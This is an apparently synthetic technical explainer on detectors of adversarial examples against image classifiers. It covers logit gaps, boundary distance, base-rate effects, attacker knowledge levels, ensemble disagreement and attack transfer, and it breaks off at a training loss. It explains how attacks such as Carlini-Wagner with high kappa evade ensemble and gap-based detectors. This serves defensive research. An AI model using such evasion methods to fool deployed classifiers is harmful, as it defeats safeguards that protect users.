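# Four families of adversarial example detectors and their limits far from the decision boundary

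## What an adversarial example is and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label while its true label stays the same. In the best-known illustration, from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Adding a faint pattern of noise makes the network label it a gibbon, although the picture looks the same to a person. An adversarial example detector is a test that runs beside the classifier and tries to flag such inputs, so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person.

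The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known cases to 1988 and mentions work from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later coined the term "adversarial example" and showed that deep networks for image classification have the same weakness. Most attacks and detectors since then concern images.

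Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act. They put detection at the last stage, inference, where the defender controls only the incoming inputs. Purification (cleaning the input before classifying it) belongs to the same stage, whereas adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels, happens much earlier. Part of the appeal of a detector is that it usually leaves the classifier unchanged. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, compare eighteen methods for detecting adversarial examples, and all but one work on an already trained network.

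### From input to label

A neural network classifier is a chain of functions, its layers. If x is an image, written as a long list of pixel values, the network computes

F(x) = f⁽ᵏ⁾(… f⁽²⁾(f⁽¹⁾(x))),

so that each layer works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Near the end of the chain the network has one score per class, the logits z₁ to zₘ, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

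pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change them, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits, here 2. When the gap is zero, two classes tie for first place and the input lies on the decision boundary. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) defines the boundary the same way, as the set of points at which two classes share the largest score.

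A network's top probability is a poor guide to whether its label can be trusted. Networks tend to be overconfident, as Lust and Condurache point out, and for this reason separate detectors have largely replaced the network's own confidence. An attacker can also target the probability directly. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, list high confidence in the false label among an attacker's possible goals.

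### How large a change is

In the formal version that Aldahdooh and colleagues give, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for an image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is the largest change allowed. This asks for less than the definition in words. It takes for granted that the classifier had x right to begin with, and it contains nothing about the true label of x′; the small ε stands in for that, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot turn one thing into another. Sometimes the stand-in fails. Miller and colleagues describe an attack that alters few pixels but alters them a lot, and some of the handwritten digits it produces are ambiguous to people too. The attack's inventors counted these as successes. A digit that people can no longer read is a poor example of a classifier's error, and a detector that flags it has proved rather little.

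The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two most important norms here are L2 and L-infinity. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a size of 1 under both norms, which is about thirty times larger than the first change by L-infinity but clearly smaller by L2. A claim that a detector catches "small" perturbations therefore means little without the norm used to measure them.

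Researchers test detectors against a small set of standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It finds the direction in which each pixel must change to increase the classifier's loss (the error that training tries to reduce), then moves every pixel in its direction by the same amount. This makes it an L-infinity attack, as Aldahdooh and colleagues say. Lust and Condurache describe the limit as an L1 norm, but that does not match the formula they give below it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps and brings the image back within the permitted distance after each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small change that gives a wrong class the highest score. Its kappa setting is the logit gap the attack must reach before its result counts as finished. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs several different attacks that need no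 manual tuning, so a defence cannot look good merely because a tester set up an attack badly.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a number D(x), the detector score, for each input x. The system rejects the input if D(x) is at least a threshold T. Detectors differ only in how they compute D. The user chooses T based on how many false alarms and missed attacks they can tolerate.

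The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering T raises both, and a detector that flags everything scores 100% on each, so neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible T gives a curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

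AUC is computed without choosing a threshold, so it can hide how well a detector works at the threshold a user needs. Suppose one detector gives 90% of adversarial inputs a higher score than any clean input and gives the other 10% the same distribution of scores as clean inputs. Suppose a second detector gives every adversarial input a score above 95% of the clean inputs and below the other 5%. Both have an AUC of 95%. But a user who can tolerate no false alarms will catch 90% of attacks with the first detector and none with the second, which catches nothing until the false positive rate reaches 5%.

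Rates also depend on which attacked and clean inputs the tester uses. Miller and colleagues note that the figures can vary with the strength of the attack, so a true positive rate applies to a particular attack at particular settings. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, a detector paper from 2021, excludes clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong from the detector's task, and Lust and Condurache describe the usual experiment as comparing attacked images with clean ones that the network labels correctly. This exclusion is reasonable, but it can make a detector that reacts to closeness to the decision boundary look better than it would in use, because many misclassified clean inputs lie near the boundary and the detector would flag those too.

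The larger distortion comes from the proportion of adversarial inputs in the test set. Test sets usually contain as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, but real streams of inputs rarely do. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 adversarial inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, which makes 49,995 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 527 is a real attack. On a balanced test set, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

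The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of adversarial inputs in the stream, the share of alarms that are correct is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

with TPR and FPR for the two rates. When π is tiny, the false positive rate decides the outcome almost alone. Keeping the true positive rate at 95% and the stream as before:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
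|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 48.7% |

Raising the true positive rate to a perfect 100% would add five correct alarms in each row and change little else.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a system that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Drawing on studies of plant operators, he judged that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still lists the base-rate fallacy among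 the field's pitfalls, along with performance measures that ignore the need for few false positives.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, and an attacker may send far more. False alarms also vary in how much disruption they cause. Stopping a car is much more disruptive than asking a user to take a second photograph. NIST recounts a study by Apruzzese and colleagues that measured a real proportion, using a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends the pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, about 2%. The attackers had used only cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. The count covers only pages that the system had marked as uncertain, so it leaves out any adversarial page that the system misclassified with high confidence.

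### What the attacker knows

A detector's results also depend on whether the attacker was trying to evade it. Attackers are usually grouped into three levels of knowledge, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) takes from a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner. An unaware attacker knows the classifier's parameters but not that a detector exists. A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector is in place but not its parameters or training data, and so has to build an approximation. An informed attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and can look for an input that defeats both at once.

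An attacker can know the classifier without knowing the detector, and papers differ on which knowledge "white-box" covers. *RAID* (2020), a detector paper, uses the term for full knowledge of the classifier, and calls an attacker who is unaware of the detector "static" and one who knows about it "adaptive". *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* uses "white-box" for full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. An attacker without access to the classifier can build a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the original classifier. One explanation for transfer, reported by NIST, is that different models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide.

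Researchers disagree about which level of attacker knowledge should count. Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know the classifier in full, since secrecy is unreliable protection, but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of the detector. NIST asks for strong attacks adapted to the defence, and cites defences that looked sound under weak tests but failed under stronger ones, including ten detectors in a single paper. On either view, failure against an unaware attacker is hard to explain away, while success shows only that a detector works when nobody is trying to evade it. An unaware attacker may well raise kappa in the Carlini-Wagner attack to make its results transfer better, and so produce confident errors without having the detector in mind.

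### Four families and three kinds of error

Researchers have proposed a great many detectors and are still at it; *GraphRectify* (2026), for instance, concerns the transfer of detectors from one neural network to another. Lust and Condurache sort them by core principle:

- Ensemble methods run the input through several slightly different networks and treat disagreement among their outputs as suspicious.
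- Metric methods measure how far the network's response to the input, often its activations, departs from its response to the training data.
- Inconsistency methods transform the input a little, for example by smoothing it, and check whether the prediction changes.
- Generative methods use a model of the training data to move the input towards that data, and compare the network's output before and after.

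The grouping covers more than attacks because Lust and Condurache wanted to join three fields that had developed separately, each concerned with inputs on which a network is likely to be wrong. The families are spread unevenly across these fields. Of the eighteen methods in their table for adversarial examples, twelve are metric methods, four are generative and two are inconsistency methods. None is listed as an ensemble method, although one of the twelve metric methods, by Feinman and colleagues, also runs the network several times with randomly chosen connections switched off. The survey counts this technique as an ensemble elsewhere.

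The three fields correspond to three kinds of input. The field of predictive uncertainty deals with ordinary inputs that lie so close to a decision boundary that a little noise or a slightly misplaced boundary is enough to put them on the wrong side. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data in some general way, like a photograph of a house number given to a network trained on handwritten digits. Adversarial examples are defined by their origin rather than their location, because somebody selected or built them to cause an error. Lust and Condurache write that, depending on the attack, they may lie near a boundary, out of distribution, or in what the paper calls "low probability pockets".

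A pocket is a small region inside the territory of one class where training data were so sparse that the network assigned it to another class. If a two-class problem is drawn with one class in red and the other in blue, a pocket appears as a patch of blue inside the red area, well away from the main border. An attacker can search for pockets, though an ordinary input can also land in one by accident.

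They go further and state that adversarial examples are often neither close to a boundary nor far from ordinary data. If so, a detector that checks only for closeness to the boundary, or only for strangeness, would catch only some of them. However, they give no measurement to support this, and they rely on an intuitive idea of "close". A pocket has its own boundary, so an input inside one may have a large logit gap and still need only a very small change to switch labels.

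## What near and far from the decision boundary mean

An input can therefore be far from the decision boundary by one measure and right beside it by another. Papers on detection use "near" and "far" for at least three quantities, often without saying which:

- The logit gap is the winning class's lead in scores.
- The distance in input space is the size of the smallest change to the input that makes the classifier give it a different label.
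- The distance from the training data describes how unusual the input is, and has nothing to do with the boundary.

The terms "near-boundary input" and "far-boundary input" refer to the logit gap.

### From logit gap to probability

With only two classes, the softmax probability of the winning class depends on the gap g alone:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

| Logit gap | Probability of the winning class |
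|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 |

The probability barely changes once the gap is large. Raising the gap from 0.2 to 2 adds 33 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds less than 0.01 percentage points. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes this saturation as a loss of information about how difficult an input is. Two inputs whose probabilities both round to 100% can have very different gaps.

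With more than two classes, the gap alone doesn't determine the top probability. If a ten-class network has a gap of 2, its top probability is close to 0.88 when only one rival has a serious score, but 0.45 when all nine rivals tie for second place. This matters when comparing papers, because some set their thresholds in probabilities. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks on text classifiers and counts an adversarial example as far-boundary once its top probability reaches 0.9, or 0.7 on a dataset with three classes. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 with two classes, while 0.7 guarantees a gap of only 0.85 with three. In this paper, "far" means roughly as confident as usual, because *ADDMU* sets its thresholds so that attacked texts have about the same average confidence as ordinary ones.

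The logit gap also has no natural unit, so a gap of 5 can be large for one network and ordinary for another. Lust and Condurache describe temperature scaling, a remedy for overconfidence that divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. Dividing by 10 turns a gap of 20 into a gap of 2 and lowers the two-class probability to 0.88, but no input changes its label, so the boundary doesn't move.

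### From logit gap to distance

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the input margin as the shortest distance an input must move before its predicted label changes. The paper notes that nobody can compute this distance exactly for deep networks in general. A rough estimate needs only the gap between the two highest logits and the gradient of that gap.

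Let g(x) be the logit gap at x. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast the gap changes as each pixel value changes. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ.

Among all changes of L2 length r, the one that shrinks the gap fastest points directly against the gradient, and it shrinks the gap by r‖∇g(x)‖. The gap therefore reaches zero at about

r = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

With a gap of 20 and a gradient norm of 40, the input is 0.5 from the boundary, and a two-class network would give it a probability of 0.999999998. If the change needed to reach the boundary is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, each value moves by only about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. An input with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 2 has a probability of only 0.88, but it is twice as far from the boundary, at a distance of 1.

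For the L-infinity norm, the formula's divisor is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient instead of its Euclidean length. The runner-up is not always the nearest class. If a third class trails by 24 but has a gradient norm of 80, the input reaches that class at a distance of 0.3. The formula also uses the gradient only at x, so the estimate is wrong if the gap shrinks faster or more slowly further along the path. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports curvature in both directions at every boundary point measured, although adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

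One version of the formula is exact, but it measures distance somewhere else. Feature space is the space of a network's activations just before its last layer. That layer is linear, so the boundary between classes i and j is flat in feature space, and the distance to it is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If the divisor is the same for every pair of classes, the logit gap is proportional to the distance in feature space. The earlier layers, however, can turn a tiny change in pixels into a long move in feature space.

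Ngnawé and colleagues tested how well the logit gap can substitute for distance to the decision boundary in input space. For each of 32 adversarially trained networks, they used an attack to look for the nearest differently labelled point to each of 10,000 test images, then checked whether the gap ranked the images in the same order as the distance. The Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and all but three networks scored above 0.7. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.28 means that the two measures order 64% of image pairs the same way, and 0.85 means about 92%. The gap can therefore be a good substitute for distance, but each network has to be checked first. *Softmax is not Enough* goes further and treats geometric distance as proportional to the largest logit. This cannot hold in general, because adding 10 to every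 logit raises the largest one without moving the boundary.

The 32 networks had all been trained with methods meant to push the boundary away from the data. In ordinary networks, almost every image is close to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary around 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, all of which their networks classified correctly. The standard network's accuracy fell from 95.25% to 51.43% at an L2 distance of 0.1, to 1.91% at 0.25 and to zero at 0.5. Relative to the starting accuracy, that puts the boundary within 0.1 of about 46 of the 100 images and within 0.5 of all of them. For every image, the search found the standard network's boundary within 0.5 in ten mutually perpendicular directions. The adversarially trained network kept 65.4% accuracy at 0.5, so about 72 of the images kept their label at that distance. The search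 may have missed closer boundary points, so the true distances could be shorter than reported but not longer.

### Where an attack stops

Many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop as soon as the label flips. Yin and colleagues explain that attacks on text usually edit words until the prediction changes, then return the result. At that point the new class has only just become more probable than the old one, so the two highest probabilities are usually close. A detector tested on such examples may have learned little more than to recognise this small gap. PGD, if it runs for a fixed number of steps, keeps increasing the loss after the flip and can end with a large gap.

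The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the stopping point adjustable. In the version that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use against detectors, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. The second falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, until it is larger by kappa. After that the second term is constant, and the first pulls the image back towards the original. With kappa at 0, the search settles where the target logit is only just the largest. With kappa at 5, it continues until the target logit leads by 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993 in a two-class problem. Carlini and Wagner call the results low-confidence and high-confidence adversarial examples. They apply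 the loss to logits because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of the constant c could balance them against the size of the change.

More confidence usually requires a larger change. Suppose the original image has a gap of 20 over the target class and the gap shrinks by 40 per unit of distance all the way. The label flips at 0.5, and the target class leads by 20 at a distance of 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, turn this into a guarantee. If q is the gap, x̂ the adversarial example made from x by a change δ, and L the network's Lipschitz constant (an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input), then under the L2 norm

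q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖ − q(x).

If √2 · L is 40 and the original gap is 20, a change of length 0.6 can produce a lead of at most 4. An attacker limited to small changes therefore cannot reach high confidence on a network whose output changes slowly. For standard networks, the provable values of L are too large for this limit to be useful.

Raising kappa cannot move an adversarial example farther than ‖δ‖ from the decision boundary in input space, because the original image is only ‖δ‖ away and has a different label. A "far-boundary" adversarial example made with a small change therefore has a large logit gap, and may also be far from the boundary in feature space, but it is still close to the boundary in pixel space.

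This suggests a detector that ignores confidence and searches the surroundings of each input for another label. The simpler of Zhang and colleagues' two practical detectors amounts to this. It looks for a nearby input z′ that weakens the label of the input z, and flags z if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), with both gaps measured for the label of z. This condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0, which means that the label has lost its lead. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every attacked image in the main test, but it also flagged 15.3% of clean images with a search radius of 0.05, 29.5% with a radius of 0.1 and 92.7% with a radius of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms partly to the many clean images that lie near the boundary, which fits the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured on a different network. Adversarial training helps here too, and cut the second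 detector's false positive rate at a radius of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

### Distance from the training data

Neither the gap nor the distance to the boundary measures how far an input is from the training data. An input can lie far from the boundary in a region with no training examples, and the network may still be confident there. Measuring distance from the data requires choosing a space and reference points. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the distance in feature space to the average training example of a class. It reports a rank correlation of about 0.39 between this distance and softmax confidence, so the two overlap only in part. The paper warns that this is a simple measure and that a better one might behave differently.

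Feature space also explains the statement by Lust and Condurache that adversarial examples are often neither close to a boundary nor far from ordinary data. They mean distance in feature space, so the statement is compatible with a boundary only a few brightness steps away in pixels. Other authors attach the same words to other quantities:

| Work | Quantity behind "far", "distance" or "high-confidence" |
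|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Logit gap in favour of the target class |
| Yin and colleagues | Probability of the predicted class |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gap between the two highest outputs, which they tie to the L2 size of the change |
| Paiton and colleagues | L2 distance to the boundary in input space |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | Mainly L-infinity distance to the boundary in input space, with the logit gap as a substitute; for out-of-distribution inputs, distance from the training distribution |
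| Lust and Condurache | Distance in feature space, either from the boundary or from in-distribution data |
| *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* | Geometric distance to the boundary, which it equates with the largest logit up to a constant factor |
| *ShiftGuard* | Distance from class averages in feature space |

### Four situations for a detector

An input can have a small or large logit gap and be near or far from the training data, which gives four cases. The examples below are inputs to a network trained on handwritten digits.

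| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Near the boundary (small gap)** | A clean digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9 | A photograph of a house number, for which 3 and 8 nearly tie |
| **Far from the boundary (large gap)** | An altered 7 that the network labels 1 with a gap of 20, and whose activations resemble those of ordinary 1s | An altered 7 that the network labels 1 with a gap of 20, and whose activations resemble those of no training digit |

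A test for small gaps will flag the ambiguous digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though nobody has tampered with it and the network may label it correctly. An attack with kappa at 0 can produce an image with the same gap, so a detector needs further evidence, such as a trace of the perturbation, to tell the two apart. A user who only wants to avoid unreliable labels may be content to reject both, but for a user who wants to catch attacks, the ambiguous digit is a false alarm. Where attacks are rare, such digits may well account for most of the alarms.

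A test for small gaps and a test for distance from the training data would both flag the house number. But it is not an adversarial example either, so whether flagging it counts as correct depends on what the detector is for.

A test for small gaps does not flag the altered 7 with unusual activations. Detecting it requires measuring its distance from the training data in a representation where it differs from ordinary 7s. Its pixels may be almost identical to those of an ordinary 7, and the difference may appear only in certain layers of the network.

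The altered 7 with ordinary activations passes both tests. A detector can catch it only with evidence beyond the gap and those activations, such as a conflict between the label and the digit still visible in the image. Stricter thresholds on the two tests would not help, because most clean, clearly written digits also have large gaps and ordinary activations, and the detector must accept them.

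## Disagreement among an ensemble of models

Ensemble methods treat disagreement among networks as a sign that an input may be adversarial. For example, one network may label an altered 7 as a 1 while another still labels it a 7. Lust and Condurache expect ensembles to be the slowest of the four families because several networks have to process every input.

### Where the members come from

The simplest way to get several networks is to train the same architecture several times, starting from different random weights. Each run ends with different final weights, even with identical training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used this method in 2017 to build what researchers now call a deep ensemble. They also mixed adversarial images into the training data and averaged the members' outputs at test time.

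Monte Carlo dropout builds an ensemble from a single trained network. Dropout deletes random connections during training to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) left it on, so each run deletes a different set of connections. Twenty runs on one image therefore amount to twenty slightly different networks that share the same trained weights.

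In a Bayesian neural network like those Blundell and colleagues trained in 2015, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Drawing one value from every distribution produces one member of the ensemble. Riquelme and colleagues made only the last layer random, so the rest of the network runs only once per input.

The members of an ensemble can also be trained to classify different sets of classes. Vyas and colleagues (2018) divided the classes into groups and, for each group, trained one network to classify the remaining classes, using the group itself as out-of-distribution data. They designed the method for out-of-distribution inputs.

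### Scoring the disagreement

The crudest score is the vote share, the fraction of members that give the most popular label. It ignores how confident each member is. A variance score keeps that information. If p₁(c) to p_K(c) are the probabilities that K members give to class c, and p̄(c) is their average, the variance for that class is

V(c) = (1/K) · Σₖ (pₖ(c) − p̄(c))²,

and the detector averages V(c) over the classes. *AMDS* (2026), a system for detecting intrusions in computer networks, scores disagreement this way across six classifiers of very different kinds, including tree-based, linear and neural ones.

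Mutual information separates two reasons why an averaged prediction can be uncertain. The entropy of a prediction,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c), summed over the classes,

is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) · Σₖ H(pₖ).

If every member gives 50% to a 4 and 50% to a 9, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the members are both 1 bit, so their difference, I, is 0. If half the members are certain of a 4 and the other half are certain of a 9, the average prediction is the same, but each member's entropy is 0, so I is 1 bit.

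The table below shows all three scores for an ensemble of five models. It includes only two classes for each input to keep the sums short.

| Input | Members' probabilities | Votes | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digit between a 4 and a 9 | For 4: 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40, 0.25 | 3 to 2 | 0.037 | 0.11 bits |
| Altered 7 that fools one member | For 1: 0.97, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 to 4 | 0.141 | 0.56 bits |
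| Altered 7 that fools all five | For 1: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 5 to 0 | 0.0002 | 0.005 bits |

By vote share, the clean but ambiguous digit is the most suspicious of the three. Variance and mutual information rank the altered 7 that fools one member well above it, because one member that disagrees confidently raises these scores more than several that disagree weakly. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) discuss why mutual information seems to work for this task, describe cases in which Monte Carlo dropout fails, and propose ensembles as a remedy.

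No choice of disagreement score helps detect the altered 7 that fools all five models. The models agree on it about as well as they would on a clearly written 1, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also reject many clean digits.

The detector by Feinman and colleagues (2017) pairs a dropout score with a comparison between the input's activations and those of the training data, and flags the input if either check finds something abnormal. (*ADDMU*, the detector for text, has a dropout score too.)

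### Why near-boundary inputs split the members

The case for using disagreement as a warning comes down to a short argument:

1. The members place the decision boundary slightly differently.
2. The input lies in the region where their boundaries differ.
3. Therefore some members put it on one side and some on the other.

For ordinary inputs near the boundary, the argument works well. Suppose the members' logit gaps for an input are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the average gap is 0.5, five members disagree on the label in about 84% of cases. This falls to 11% for an average gap of 2, and to about one case in 700,000 for a gap of 5. An ensemble is therefore fairly good at finding inputs that a slightly different network would have labelled differently, which is why most ensemble methods come from the field of predictive uncertainty.

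*Learning from Peers* (2025), a paper on training ensembles, also says that adversarial examples on which the members disagree lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary, while those that all members get wrong lie far from it.

An attacker, however, chooses the input deliberately, so whether the members disagree about it depends on how much an attack on one member changes the others' outputs. Let A be the network from the earlier example, with a logit gap of 20 and a gradient norm of 40. A change of length r directly against A's gradient shrinks A's gap by 40r. If member B has the same gap and gradient norm for the same two classes, but its gradient is at an angle θ to A's, the same change shrinks B's gap by only 40r · cos θ.

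| cos θ | Size of change that flips B | Wrong label's lead in A by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 180 |
| 0 | None | None |

With cos θ at 0.5, an attack that stops as soon as A changes its label leaves B with a gap of 10, so the ensemble disagrees. An attack with kappa set above 20 moves the image past both boundaries, and the disagreement disappears. This calculation assumes constant gradients, which real networks don't have, but it shows why more confident adversarial examples tend to transfer better. It also shows why the premise that the input lies between the members' boundaries fails for far-boundary adversarial examples in particular.

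An attacker who can see the whole ensemble doesn't need transfer at all, since he can attack the average of the members' logits directly.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues found that the training data can cause different models' gradients to line up. Some patterns in images predict the label well but are so fragile that a tiny change can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but networks learn them because they improve accuracy. Networks trained separately on the same dataset will learn many of the same patterns, so a change that adds the fragile pattern of another class will mislead all of them.

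To test this idea, they altered training images until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, attached that label to the image, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. If the alterations were only glitches of the first network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When the wrong labels were random, the new network labelled 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When the wrong label was always the next class in the list, the new network still labelled 33.4% correctly, although a network that relied on the visible content would have got every test image wrong.

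Some adversarial examples instead exploit a quirk of one particular set of weights. Crawford and colleagues call these "bugs". To count them, they attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and passed the successful adversarial examples to four more networks that differed only in their random start. They then measured how far each alteration moved the four networks' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved.

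| Largest change per pixel value | Share of successful examples that score below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

A detector built from reseeded networks should catch most successful attacks of size 1/255, because they barely change the outputs of the other four networks. Those attacks are also the least useful to an attacker, since about two-thirds of images keep their correct label at that size. The results are more worrying at 8/255, a common setting in tests on CIFAR-10, where almost every adversarial example also affects the other networks. However, a score above 0.1 does not mean that those networks predict the wrong label, so the table does not show detection rates.

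Crawford and colleagues also made adversarial examples designed not to transfer to the other networks, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. Accuracy fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with next-class labels, about the same as guessing. So the examples that transfer are the ones that carry information about the classes, as must be true if Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is right.

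Whether an adversarial example fools every member of an ensemble depends a good deal on the members' architectures, not only on the data they share. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with changes of up to 16/255 and tried them on other networks. A basic iterative attack, similar to PGD, fooled the ResNet-50 itself in 99.6% of cases, an older convolutional network (VGG-16) in 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, in 7.5%. One of the stronger attacks in the same comparison reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer, so an ensemble of unlike architectures is less safe than it would look from the basic attack alone.

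Ensembles of closely related models offer less protection. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between small and large versions of the same design, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7. Shared pretraining may matter as well, since *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that it is strongly associated with transfer. This is a drawback of building an ensemble by fine-tuning the same public model several times, although doing so takes less compute than training each model from scratch.

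Attempts to predict transfer from a general measure of similarity have been less successful. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared the activations of many convolutional networks and found that all pairs had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, out of a maximum of 1. A decision tree could predict transfer rates with over 90% accuracy for some attacks, but the results varied with the subset of the data, and Klause and Bunzel doubt that the method generalises yet.

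The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training stops attacks from transferring between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that attacks can transfer between adversarially trained networks even when their architectures differ. But in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, 36.6% of the successful attacks of size 8/255 on an adversarially trained network barely changed the outputs of copies trained from different random seeds, compared with 0.2% for a standard network. The figure dropped to 3.5% only at size 32/255. Adversarial training seems to increase the attack size needed for transfer, but not prevent it.

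### An ensemble trained to disagree

In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) published an ensemble detection method whose training addresses the problem that adversarial examples transfer between models. Three years later, Lust and Condurache concluded from this transfer that ensembles are poorly suited to adversarial examples, and incorrectly added that the field of adversarial example detection contained no ensemble methods.

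Their five networks train together on a loss with two parts:

J = J_e + λ · J_a.

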